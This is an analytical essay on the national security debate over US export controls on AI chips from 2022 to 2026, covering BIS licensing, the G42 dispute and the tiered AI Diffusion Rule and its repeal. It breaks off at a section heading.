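# The national security case against loosening AI chip export controls, 2022 to December 2026

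## AI chips, export licences and the first controls, 2022 to 2024

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. AI chips are the processors that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the best ones, which gives the US government considerable influence over who gets them.

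People disagree about how officials should use that power. Security hawks, meaning people who put denying AI capability to rival states ahead of export sales, think selling chips more freely gives that capability to dangerous users, such as the Chinese armed forces or a government that would pass the technology on to them. Their opponents reply that a country refused American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that the United States gains influence wherever American technology becomes the standard. Much of the argument concerns countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which buy American chips legally and also do business with China.

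### Why Washington controls chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy across borders, but compute depends on physical hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the properties that make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and quantifiable, because engineers can count the operations a chip performs. High prices and a concentrated industry also help regulators. A single H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common yardstick, costs tens of thousands of dollars, and only a few firms can design or manufacture anything comparable.

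Regulators also need a measure of how powerful a chip is. US rules use total processing performance (TPP). An exporter takes the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions (a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two), multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and keeps the highest result across the different bit lengths:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

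An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the most recent chip rule, gives the same figure. TPP can be added up across chips, so officials can also use it to set limits for whole data centres. Under the rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre's chip suppliers need a licence if it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The largest AI data centres hold more than a hundred times as many.

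### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS and states what the item is, where it is going and who will use it (the "end user"). Anyone who later sends the chip on to another country (a "re-export"), or transfers it to a new user in the same country, may need another licence. The rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States, because under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Nvidia's chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, so the controls would have little effect without that rule.

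BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns, and groups A:5 and A:6 contain friendly countries. A country's group determines whether a sale there needs a licence and how officials approach the application. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" and grant them, after reviewing the deal, under a "presumption of approval". Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies and organisations that face their own restrictions.

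The controls depend heavily on what the exporter knows or ought to know. An exporter breaks the rules if it ships a chip knowing that the real recipient is forbidden, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. Once a chip has shipped, officials have few ways to track it. Ansari points out that the controls assume somebody can check the end use after the sale, spot chips moving through third countries and stop forbidden users from getting the same compute through the cloud, but provide no means of doing so. Because of this weakness, hawks want to require licences for more destinations, so that fewer chips go anywhere risky in the first place, while their opponents doubt that BIS can enforce a rule that covers most of the world.

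### Who the hawks are, and who opposes them

Shortly before the Biden administration left office, Winter-Levy (2024), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three camps in the debate in *The AI Export Dilemma*. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States, the Gulf and India. The "control" camp wants to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies, the "diffusion" camp wants to spread American AI quickly, and the "leverage" camp would trade access for concessions. Most hawks belong to the control camp, although many would accept leverage if the terms were strict enough.

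In Congress the best-known hawks of this period were Republicans. Mike Gallagher and then John Moolenaar chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Michael McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Officials under a Democratic president, Joe Biden, wrote the controls. They included his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and Alan Estevez and Thea Kendler at the Commerce Department. Among think tanks, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Institute for Progress (IFP) have argued for tight limits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most widely read version of the argument in a June 2024 memo. He argued that AI could transform weapons, science and economic growth within a few years, so the countries that hold the data centres will hold the balance of power. He did not want those data centres to be in what he called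 a "capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship".

Some hawks worry mainly about the Chinese military. Others worry about AI safety, and expect that a race among four or five AI powers would leave everyone less time for testing than a race between two. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would allow chip sales to third countries that accept security rules, incident reporting and registers of chip locations. Stricter hawks would withhold large clusters even from these countries.

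The diffusion camp includes chipmakers, the investor Marc Andreessen and researchers such as Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center. Its most serious argument is that AI may change the balance of power slowly. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy cites, hold that general-purpose technologies such as electricity did so, as whole economies learned to use them. If AI follows that pattern, keeping a rival a year or two behind at the frontier achieves little, while losing foreign markets does lasting damage. Supporters also cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. Some supporters are hawkish on China. Jacob Helberg, Donald Trump's choice for the State Department's top economic post, wanted American AI to spread because the alternative was Chinese AI "built for surveillance".

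The satellite comparison only works if a rival can fill the gap, known in this debate as backfill. In 2024 China probably could not. Winter-Levy noted that Chinese factories produced too few advanced chips for China's own needs, and so had little to export, but cautioned that this might not last. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* later argued, similarly, that in China's home market American chips would add to total compute instead of displacing Chinese chips, because Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, cannot meet domestic demand even at peak production. The backfill argument was therefore weak in 2024, and though it was rather stronger as a forecast, that matters less to a hawk who expects decisive AI within a few years.

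Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Nvidia and its competitors earn more when Washington restricts less, and cloud companies such as Microsoft want to build where land, power and capital are plentiful. On the other side, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called for strong export controls in January 2025 with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), they predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. Anthropic would profit from a rule that leaves its Chinese competitors short of chips. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence that does not come from the companies.

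### October 2022: controls on China

The Biden administration released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A week later Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for them, explained the reasoning in a public briefing (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). Kendler said that the United States had for years tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its competitors, but that for advanced chips it would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase Sullivan had used the month before. Kendler's examples were mostly military: faster and more accurate battlefield decisions, logistics, electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. Kendler also mentioned disinformation campaigns and facial recognition systems that governments use to violate human rights.

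Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between military and civilian research. For Kendler this meant that a civilian buyer in China offered little reassurance, since the army might get whatever the buyer got. The rule therefore applied to the whole country, with a presumption that licences would be denied for nearly everyone except American and allied companies operating there. Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) called the result an effective embargo.

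BIS acted unilaterally because, Estevez said, national security required the rule immediately, though talks with allies on similar controls continued. BIS later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Critics objected from the start that foreign suppliers would replace American ones, and one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the replacements would include Chinese products. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and wanted to keep them focused.

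The rule's definition of a controlled chip caused problems within months. BIS restricted a chip only if it could both perform 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800 in TPP terms) and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by designing chips with slower connections that it could legally sell in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS came to regard these chips as nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. The rule was also weak because it restricted sales only to China and Macau, which left Chinese companies free to look for restricted chips elsewhere.

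### 2023: the controls reach the Gulf

The first sign that the controls were spreading to more countries came in August 2023, when Nvidia told investors that the US government now required licences for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to certain other customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries. The sums were small at the time. Sales outside the United States, China and Taiwan made up about 13.9 percent of Nvidia's $13.5 billion in quarterly sales, or about $1.9 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia, AMD to some Middle East* (2023). Lin, in *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, pointed to resale as the reason for the new requirement, because Chinese black markets still offered both chips, presumably bought by vendors in other countries. Such sightings prove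 that some chips leaked but are very weak evidence of how many.

In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which cites credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China that contained them. BIS also wanted to close routes through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

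BIS dropped the test for connection speed, which Nvidia had designed around. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and it had enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. The second test stops a buyer from using a larger number of smaller modern chips instead. An H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold and almost ten times the 1,600 threshold.

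BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. For the first time, according to CSET, it used the location of a company's headquarters to stop evasion. A Chinese company's subsidiary now needed a licence for an H100 wherever the subsidiary was. The table shows how BIS said it would treat an H100, with examples from CSET.

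| Destination | Buyer's headquarters | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed country or Macau | Anywhere | Presumption of denial | Any buyer in China |
| Other D:1 or D:4 country | Arms-embargoed country or Macau | Presumption of denial | An Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia |
| Other D:1 or D:4 country | Elsewhere | Presumption of approval | A subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia |
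| Rest of the world | Arms-embargoed country or Macau | Case-by-case review | A Tencent subsidiary in Germany |
| Rest of the world | Elsewhere | No licence needed | A German company in Germany |

Under the new rule, officials expected to approve ordinary applications from most buyers in the Gulf, but they could first ask questions, attach conditions or delay a decision. This gave Washington new bargaining power over Gulf governments, which it soon used.

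### G42 and Microsoft

In early January 2024 Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, on the Entity List. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged, based on documents the committee had reviewed, that G42 had extensive dealings with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services. According to The Financial Express' *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024), the letter also alleged active relationships with Huawei and the Beijing Genomics Institute, both already on American blacklists, and drew attention to a network of companies around G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao.

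G42 categorically denied the allegations. In a statement in The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024), it said its commercial strategy was to align fully with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. Winter-Levy wrote that by the end of the year G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Those steps support G42's account of its direction. They also confirm that it had commercial ties to Chinese firms, but they do not settle the far more serious claim about Chinese intelligence.

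In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the Gulf company G42. The Biden administration backed the partnership, reportedly with security conditions. Supporters saw it as a model of how to use leverage, because G42 gave up Chinese technology in return for American technology. Industry sources also told Winter-Levy that the deal would bring American AI to emerging markets where Chinese firms might otherwise establish themselves.

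McCaul and Moolenaar were unconvinced, and in July they wrote to Sullivan to request an intelligence briefing before the deal entered its second phase. PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes their objection to an "unprecedented transfer of highly sensitive, U.S.-origin technology" without consulting Congress or settling the rules first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* adds that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing and reportedly discussed AI cooperation there. The two chairmen said they supported working with companies like Microsoft to strengthen America's position in AI. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, they wanted the intelligence agencies to formally assess G42's links to the Chinese party and army.

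Microsoft also complained repeatedly about how long the US government took to license the hardware for the partnership, even after G42 had reportedly cut its Chinese ties. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing used the delays as proof that the Americans were arrogant and unreliable. Hawks could answer that G42 changed its behaviour only because of the delays. Both accounts may well be true, but it is unclear how long a buyer will tolerate such delays once it has another supplier.

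### Southeast Asia and the problem of late 2024

While Washington argued about the Gulf, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. BIS's 2023 rule did not require a licence for every sale to these countries. A seller needed one only if it knew that a company from an arms-embargoed country was involved. An article in The National Law Review attributes the imports mainly to Chinese demand: companies that could no longer buy the chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries, and some chips probably went on to China as well. This is plausible, but import figures don't show who uses the chips, and American cloud companies were also building data centres in the region. Soon after the October 2023 rule, CSET warned that Chinese companies could still rent advanced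 chips from cloud providers based elsewhere. Whether the rule forbade this remained in dispute until 2026.

The Gulf states posed a different problem because they had the money and energy to host some of the world's most advanced AI systems. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the fear in Washington that leading American companies would move their training infrastructure there. A host government with access to the building could steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, or take over the whole site. Supporters of controls cited as precedents the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. The theft scenario is the more convincing of the two. A state that seized a data centre would lose its supply of new American chips, and that loss would outweigh the gain unless the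 systems inside had become extraordinarily valuable. Aschenbrenner and others who share the memo's outlook expect AI systems to become that valuable.

BIS was poorly equipped to deal with either problem one licence at a time. According to the United States Studies Centre, the average processing time for an application reached 38 days in 2023, although the number of applications had held steady, and the bureau's staff had grown only slightly. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) notes that many destinations still had no controls, which left a way for chips to reach the countries Washington most wanted to exclude. Sullivan promised a new global approach before Biden left office, and officials debated a limit on compute for each country. One industry source told Winter-Levy that a list of such limits would work as a "trustometer",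 showing every government how far the United States trusted it.

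## The three-tier rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the global approach that Sullivan had promised. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country. It exempted some buyers and set limits for others, depending on where they and their parent companies were based. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to, because BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore those requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. Because those requirements were never enforced, claims from either side about what the rule would have achieved are predictions.

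### Three groups of countries

The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places where the government already worked to prevent diversion (the movement of a legally exported chip to someone who may not have it) and where companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there needed no licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass their chips to companies from outside the tier, or rent such companies enough compute to train the most advanced models. The rule treated subsidiaries of outside companies, such as the French subsidiary of an Emirati company, as outside companies too.

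The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Earlier controls had already shut them out, and BIS left those controls unchanged. Because BIS used the arms-embargo list, Cyprus was in the same tier as North Korea even though it is a member of the European Union. The full list is in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

Every other country fell into the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen. The rule gave buyers in these countries several allowances, measured in TPP. The last column converts each allowance to H100s, at 15,832 TPP per chip.

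| Allowance in the middle tier | Limit in millions of TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Nationally trusted company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Nationally trusted company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| Nationally trusted company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

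Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the country cap. Larger orders needed an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and then refuse every further application. India and Malta had the same cap. A government could have its cap raised, up to double the original level, by agreeing to give Washington security assurances. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these agreements would align the country's export controls, clean energy work and technology security with American efforts.

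Companies could also avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user", the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) term for a buyer it has vetted in advance. A company from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for national status, one country at a time, and then receive its own allowance, which grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that this allowance was separate from the country's. The rule also let several such companies operate in the same country. The 50,000-chip cap therefore applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted, and a country with three companies holding national status could have held almost a million H100-equivalents by 2027.

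Companies from the top tier, especially the big American cloud providers, could apply for universal status instead. A single approval would let them build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their compute in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Gibson Dunn could find no precedent for such a location requirement in US export rules.

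### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced a licence requirement for model weights. It applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. That was roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-4, and Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) noted that no existing model had reached it. BIS would deny licences by default for recipients based outside the top tier.

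BIS was stricter about weights than about chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as training that makes a model refuse to help with a biological weapon. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains the weights once and then has the model's full abilities permanently. BIS used the number of operations used to train a model as a stand-in for its abilities, and acknowledged that better measures might appear.

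Companies from top-tier countries could still keep controlled weights in middle-tier countries if the building met strict security conditions. For example, they had to calculate how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights, and put a narrow, well-guarded interface on any connection that would let someone extract the weights within six months. BIS placed no new restriction on people in middle-tier countries using the models over the internet.

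The rule exempted open models because BIS judged that, for the time being, their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. The second exemption was sensible, but it meant a Chinese developer could loosen the American control by publishing a stronger open model.

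The control also covered closed models trained abroad if their developers had used chips subject to US jurisdiction, as nearly all AI chips were. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this or that foreign developers would know about it. A developer could avoid the control by publishing its weights, but CSIS pointed out that a cloud company renting out the chips cannot know in advance whether its customer will publish, and might refuse the job.

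### An example: a data centre with 100,000 chips

If a company in Malaysia, a middle-tier country, wanted to build a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the chips would total 1,583.2 million TPP (100,000 × 15,832).

Small orders would not supply enough chips for the project. At 1,700 chips per buyer each year, it would need 59 separate buyers in one year, or 20 over three years. BIS counted orders from companies with the same ultimate parent together, so the company could not lawfully create those buyers itself.

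An ordinary licence would cover at most half the project, because the country cap was 790 million TPP. If Malaysia signed an agreement and received the full doubling, the cap would rise to 1,580 million TPP, still about 200 chips short of what the project needed. Even then, the company would have to be the only one in Malaysia to have received a licence since the start of 2025. It would also need a purchase order or firm contract for each application, and would generally have one year to ship the chips.

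National status would work. The company's allowance would fall a few dozen chips short at the end of 2025 and reach about 120,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The conditions, however, were demanding:

- The company and its affiliates could have no ties to the armed forces or military intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. They also had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment.
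- It had to give BIS a list of its customers, count its chips twice a year and open its records to inspection. Applicants had to explain how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.
- The building had to meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services, with no windows around the servers and either permanent patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.
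- It could not let anyone use the chips for unlawful surveillance, censorship or other human rights abuses.

The rule is inconsistent about whether Malaysia's government would have had to sign an agreement first. One paragraph makes national status depend on an arrangement between the two governments, while another states only that Washington may seek assurances. CSIS read the rule as strongly encouraging an agreement.

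The last route was to let an American cloud company with universal status build and own the site. The company would need no agreement from Malaysia's government, but it would have to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to the new location. The harder condition was that it could place no more than 7 percent of its chips in Malaysia. To put 100,000 chips there, it would have to own about 1.43 million worldwide, with at least 1.07 million of them in the top tier. The White House expected the 7 percent share to come to hundreds of thousands of chips, but that is true only for companies that own several million. A cloud company with 500,000 chips could place 35,000 in Malaysia. CSIS thought that Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion there, would probably exceed its limit.

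With either status, the owner could not train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold in Malaysia without permission from BIS, even though the hardware would have been sufficient. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of peak speed, a fairly typical figure for training, would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. The 50,000 chips allowed under the basic country cap would take two months, and the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order limit would take nearly five years. The small-order limit was thus a physical barrier to training a frontier model, while the country cap would keep a country behind only if the leading developers' training runs kept growing well past the threshold, as BIS expected them to.

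### The reasoning behind the design

BIS assumed that scale would decide who had the most capable AI. If so, it matters greatly which governments could steal from or seize the largest data centres. BIS thought some risk of theft remained even when a vetted company built in an allied country, and that the risk was greatest for the newest models. It therefore set the allowances for national status about 12 months behind the clusters it believed the most advanced models would need. BIS wanted the delay to protect the American lead, and also to give developers and officials time to understand the dangers of each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the means to build them spread. The second aim should have appealed to the hawks who worry most about AI safety.

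BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, so it did not want to keep everything at home. It also wanted to stop spending time on harmless orders. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, fell below the 1,700-chip limit. It gave no figures, and one can tell little from a count of orders about where most of the chips go. Still, given BIS's workload, the rule could have saved it considerable time.

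Diversion was the main reason to require licences everywhere. Smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that if BIS restricted that region too, smugglers could move on to India or Latin America. A worldwide requirement leaves them no uncontrolled country to move to. Twice-yearly chip counts and customer lists would also have made missing chips easier to notice, provided BIS had the staff to check them. According to CSIS, the caps were also meant to leave fewer surplus chips for smugglers to buy.

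The rule did less to restrict remote access, the renting of chips over a network. Gibson Dunn wrote that BIS hoped to close this loophole, and the conditions barred owners of large clusters from renting them to Chinese companies for training the most advanced models. But trusted companies could still rent out chips for running existing models, except to the Chinese military and other forbidden users. The White House said this was deliberate, to leave room for ordinary uses such as banking and telecommunications.

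The Carnegie Endowment reported that officials also wanted leverage without another negotiation as slow as the one over G42. The tiered rule turned the G42 bargain into a standard offer that any company or government could read in advance. Those that gave up Chinese technology and accepted the security conditions would get more chips.

### Shell companies and small orders

The small-order exception was the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Someone who wanted chips for a forbidden user could set up several shell companies and have each buy up to 1,700 a year. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so ten shells could buy 17,000 chips a year for $425 million without applying for a licence. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the limit was higher than research and small businesses typically need. It proposed about 300 H100-equivalents, doubling each year for three years as chips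 improved.

The safeguards that defenders could cite work against a careless buyer, but a determined smuggler can lie on a form and hide behind nominal owners. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, and exporters had to sell to them directly instead of through distributors. BIS had to receive notice before any shipment of more than about 200 H100s, and shell companies with the same parent shared one allowance.

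A better defence is to compare the exception with the rules it replaced. Under the 2023 rule, a Malaysian buyer with no known Chinese connection could order any number of chips without a licence, so the exception tightened the rules for Malaysia. It loosened them for the Gulf and Central Asia, where every such purchase had needed a licence. The objection is therefore strongest for the region that worried hawks in 2024. Carnegie's lower limit would have fixed much of the problem while barely affecting genuine small buyers.

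### Friends in the middle tier

India, Israel and several European governments complained that Washington had left them out of the top tier. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier, including Poland and the Baltic states, which had been among the firmest supporters of American policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Microsoft, which had just announced a $700 million expansion in Warsaw, reported in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that Polish leaders were asking why their country had been relegated to the middle tier.

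Officially, the tiers reflected how well a country controlled exports, not its friendship with the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn similarly found that Washington believed the middle-tier governments had not yet adopted controls like its own. Defenders of the rule added that few of these countries had any prospect of reaching a 50,000-chip cap. Industry estimates cited by CSIS indicate that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the other top-tier countries.

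CSIS was not persuaded by this last point, because telling countries they are unlikely to win is different from forbidding them to try. It expected Malaysia and India to lose most. Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026, but much of that was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which gives hawks a reason to favour the cap. The cap is harder to justify for India. Its largest company, Reliance, planned a three-gigawatt data-centre campus, and Carnegie Endowment expected the country to use up its cap quickly. American cloud companies and trusted Indian firms could have exceeded the cap, but only within their own limits and on Washington's terms.

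The caps would also have allowed fewer chips as newer models came out, though the same amount of compute. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. The main problem for India was that the country cap was fixed for three years, while the leading clusters were expected to grow many times over.

The defence is weak for Poland. Carnegie considered the risk of smuggling there low and would have put the whole European Union in the top tier. It also noted that the rule gave middle-tier countries no way to move up, however good their controls became. This omission was a mistake even by the rule's own logic, because promotion was the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for better enforcement.

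Carnegie also wanted to drop the 7 percent limit, arguing that the security conditions and the 25 percent limit on all chips outside the top tier already gave enough protection. A hawk might disagree, because without the 7 percent limit a cloud company with two million chips could put 500,000 of them in a single Gulf state instead of 140,000, giving that state far more to seize or bargain with.

### Would China gain?

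Microsoft mainly objected that the caps would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. It argued that companies in the middle tier could no longer be confident of buying the compute they would need in a few years and would start to look for other suppliers, which made the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied even harder, with Oracle calling the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea".

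All three had money at stake, though Microsoft's position was more complicated. It wanted to keep the security standards, which large American cloud companies could meet more easily than local rivals, and to abolish the caps that restricted its own growth. CSIS predicted that the rule would send business to these American companies. A local firm that had borrowed billions to build a data centre could not leave it empty while waiting for national status, so it would probably lease it to an American company that already had approval.

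Biden's officials had discussed backfill, the risk that China would supply the chips America withheld, throughout the previous year. They saw no evidence that China had many chips to export, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips. CSIS agreed about the short term, but worried that middle-tier countries would slowly reduce their dependence on both the United States and China by designing simpler chips for particular tasks and by building on open models, many of them Chinese. That seems a more realistic danger than a sudden switch to Huawei, but it would have taken years, and a future administration could have changed the caps in the meantime.

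*America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (O'Brien, 2025), published six days before the rule, made a hawkish version of the objection, arguing that the rule would give Huawei the worldwide monopoly it had once sought in 5G mobile networks. Robert O'Brien was Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021 and now chairs a firm that advises companies on government policy. He argued that the rule restrained only American companies, which would lose foreign customers and fall to the second rank, while Chinese companies, with subsidies and diplomatic help from Beijing, would develop and sell advanced AI without such limits.

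O'Brien was criticizing a draft, and some of his criticism does not apply to the final rule, which left sales to 18 allies almost unrestricted and gave American cloud companies a way to build data centers in most other countries. The comparison with 5G is also doubtful, because Huawei had plenty of network equipment to sell but few AI chips to spare. Other China hawks disagreed with him. Amodei and Pottinger, who had been O'Brien's deputy, praised the rule's approach in their January article, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with it.

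O'Brien and Pottinger both wanted China to lose the contest over AI, and whose position is stronger depends largely on how soon Chinese factories could supply the rest of the world with chips. If they needed many more years, the United States would lose some sales and goodwill because of the caps, but few customers would go to Huawei. O'Brien's warning would be much stronger if they needed only two or three, because the country caps would have been tightest just as an alternative appeared. BIS planned to review the allowances every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but had not set any for the years after 2027.

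## The repeal of May 2025 and the argument about a gap in controls

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the tiered rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date. The new rule did not take effect until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Hawks had warned about this kind of gap in controls two weeks before the May announcement.

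### What BIS announced

BIS explained the repeal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It expected the rule to stifle American innovation, burden companies, and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

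Some of the pressure to repeal the rule came from Congress. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, seven Republican senators wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in April, arguing that the rule would send buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Nvidia had called the rule a "sweeping overreach" in January, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the company welcomed the plan to drop it.

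A year later, however, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the tiered rule was still legally in effect and that the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department replied that it had only announced the start of a process. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce the rule.

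Exporters meanwhile had to decide how far to trust a promise posted on a website. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes one speaker who called this "a really scary place to be", because officials had talked of tougher penalties and more time to prosecute old violations. The uncertainty lasted much longer than the industry expected. BIS sent a draft rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

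### The three guidance documents

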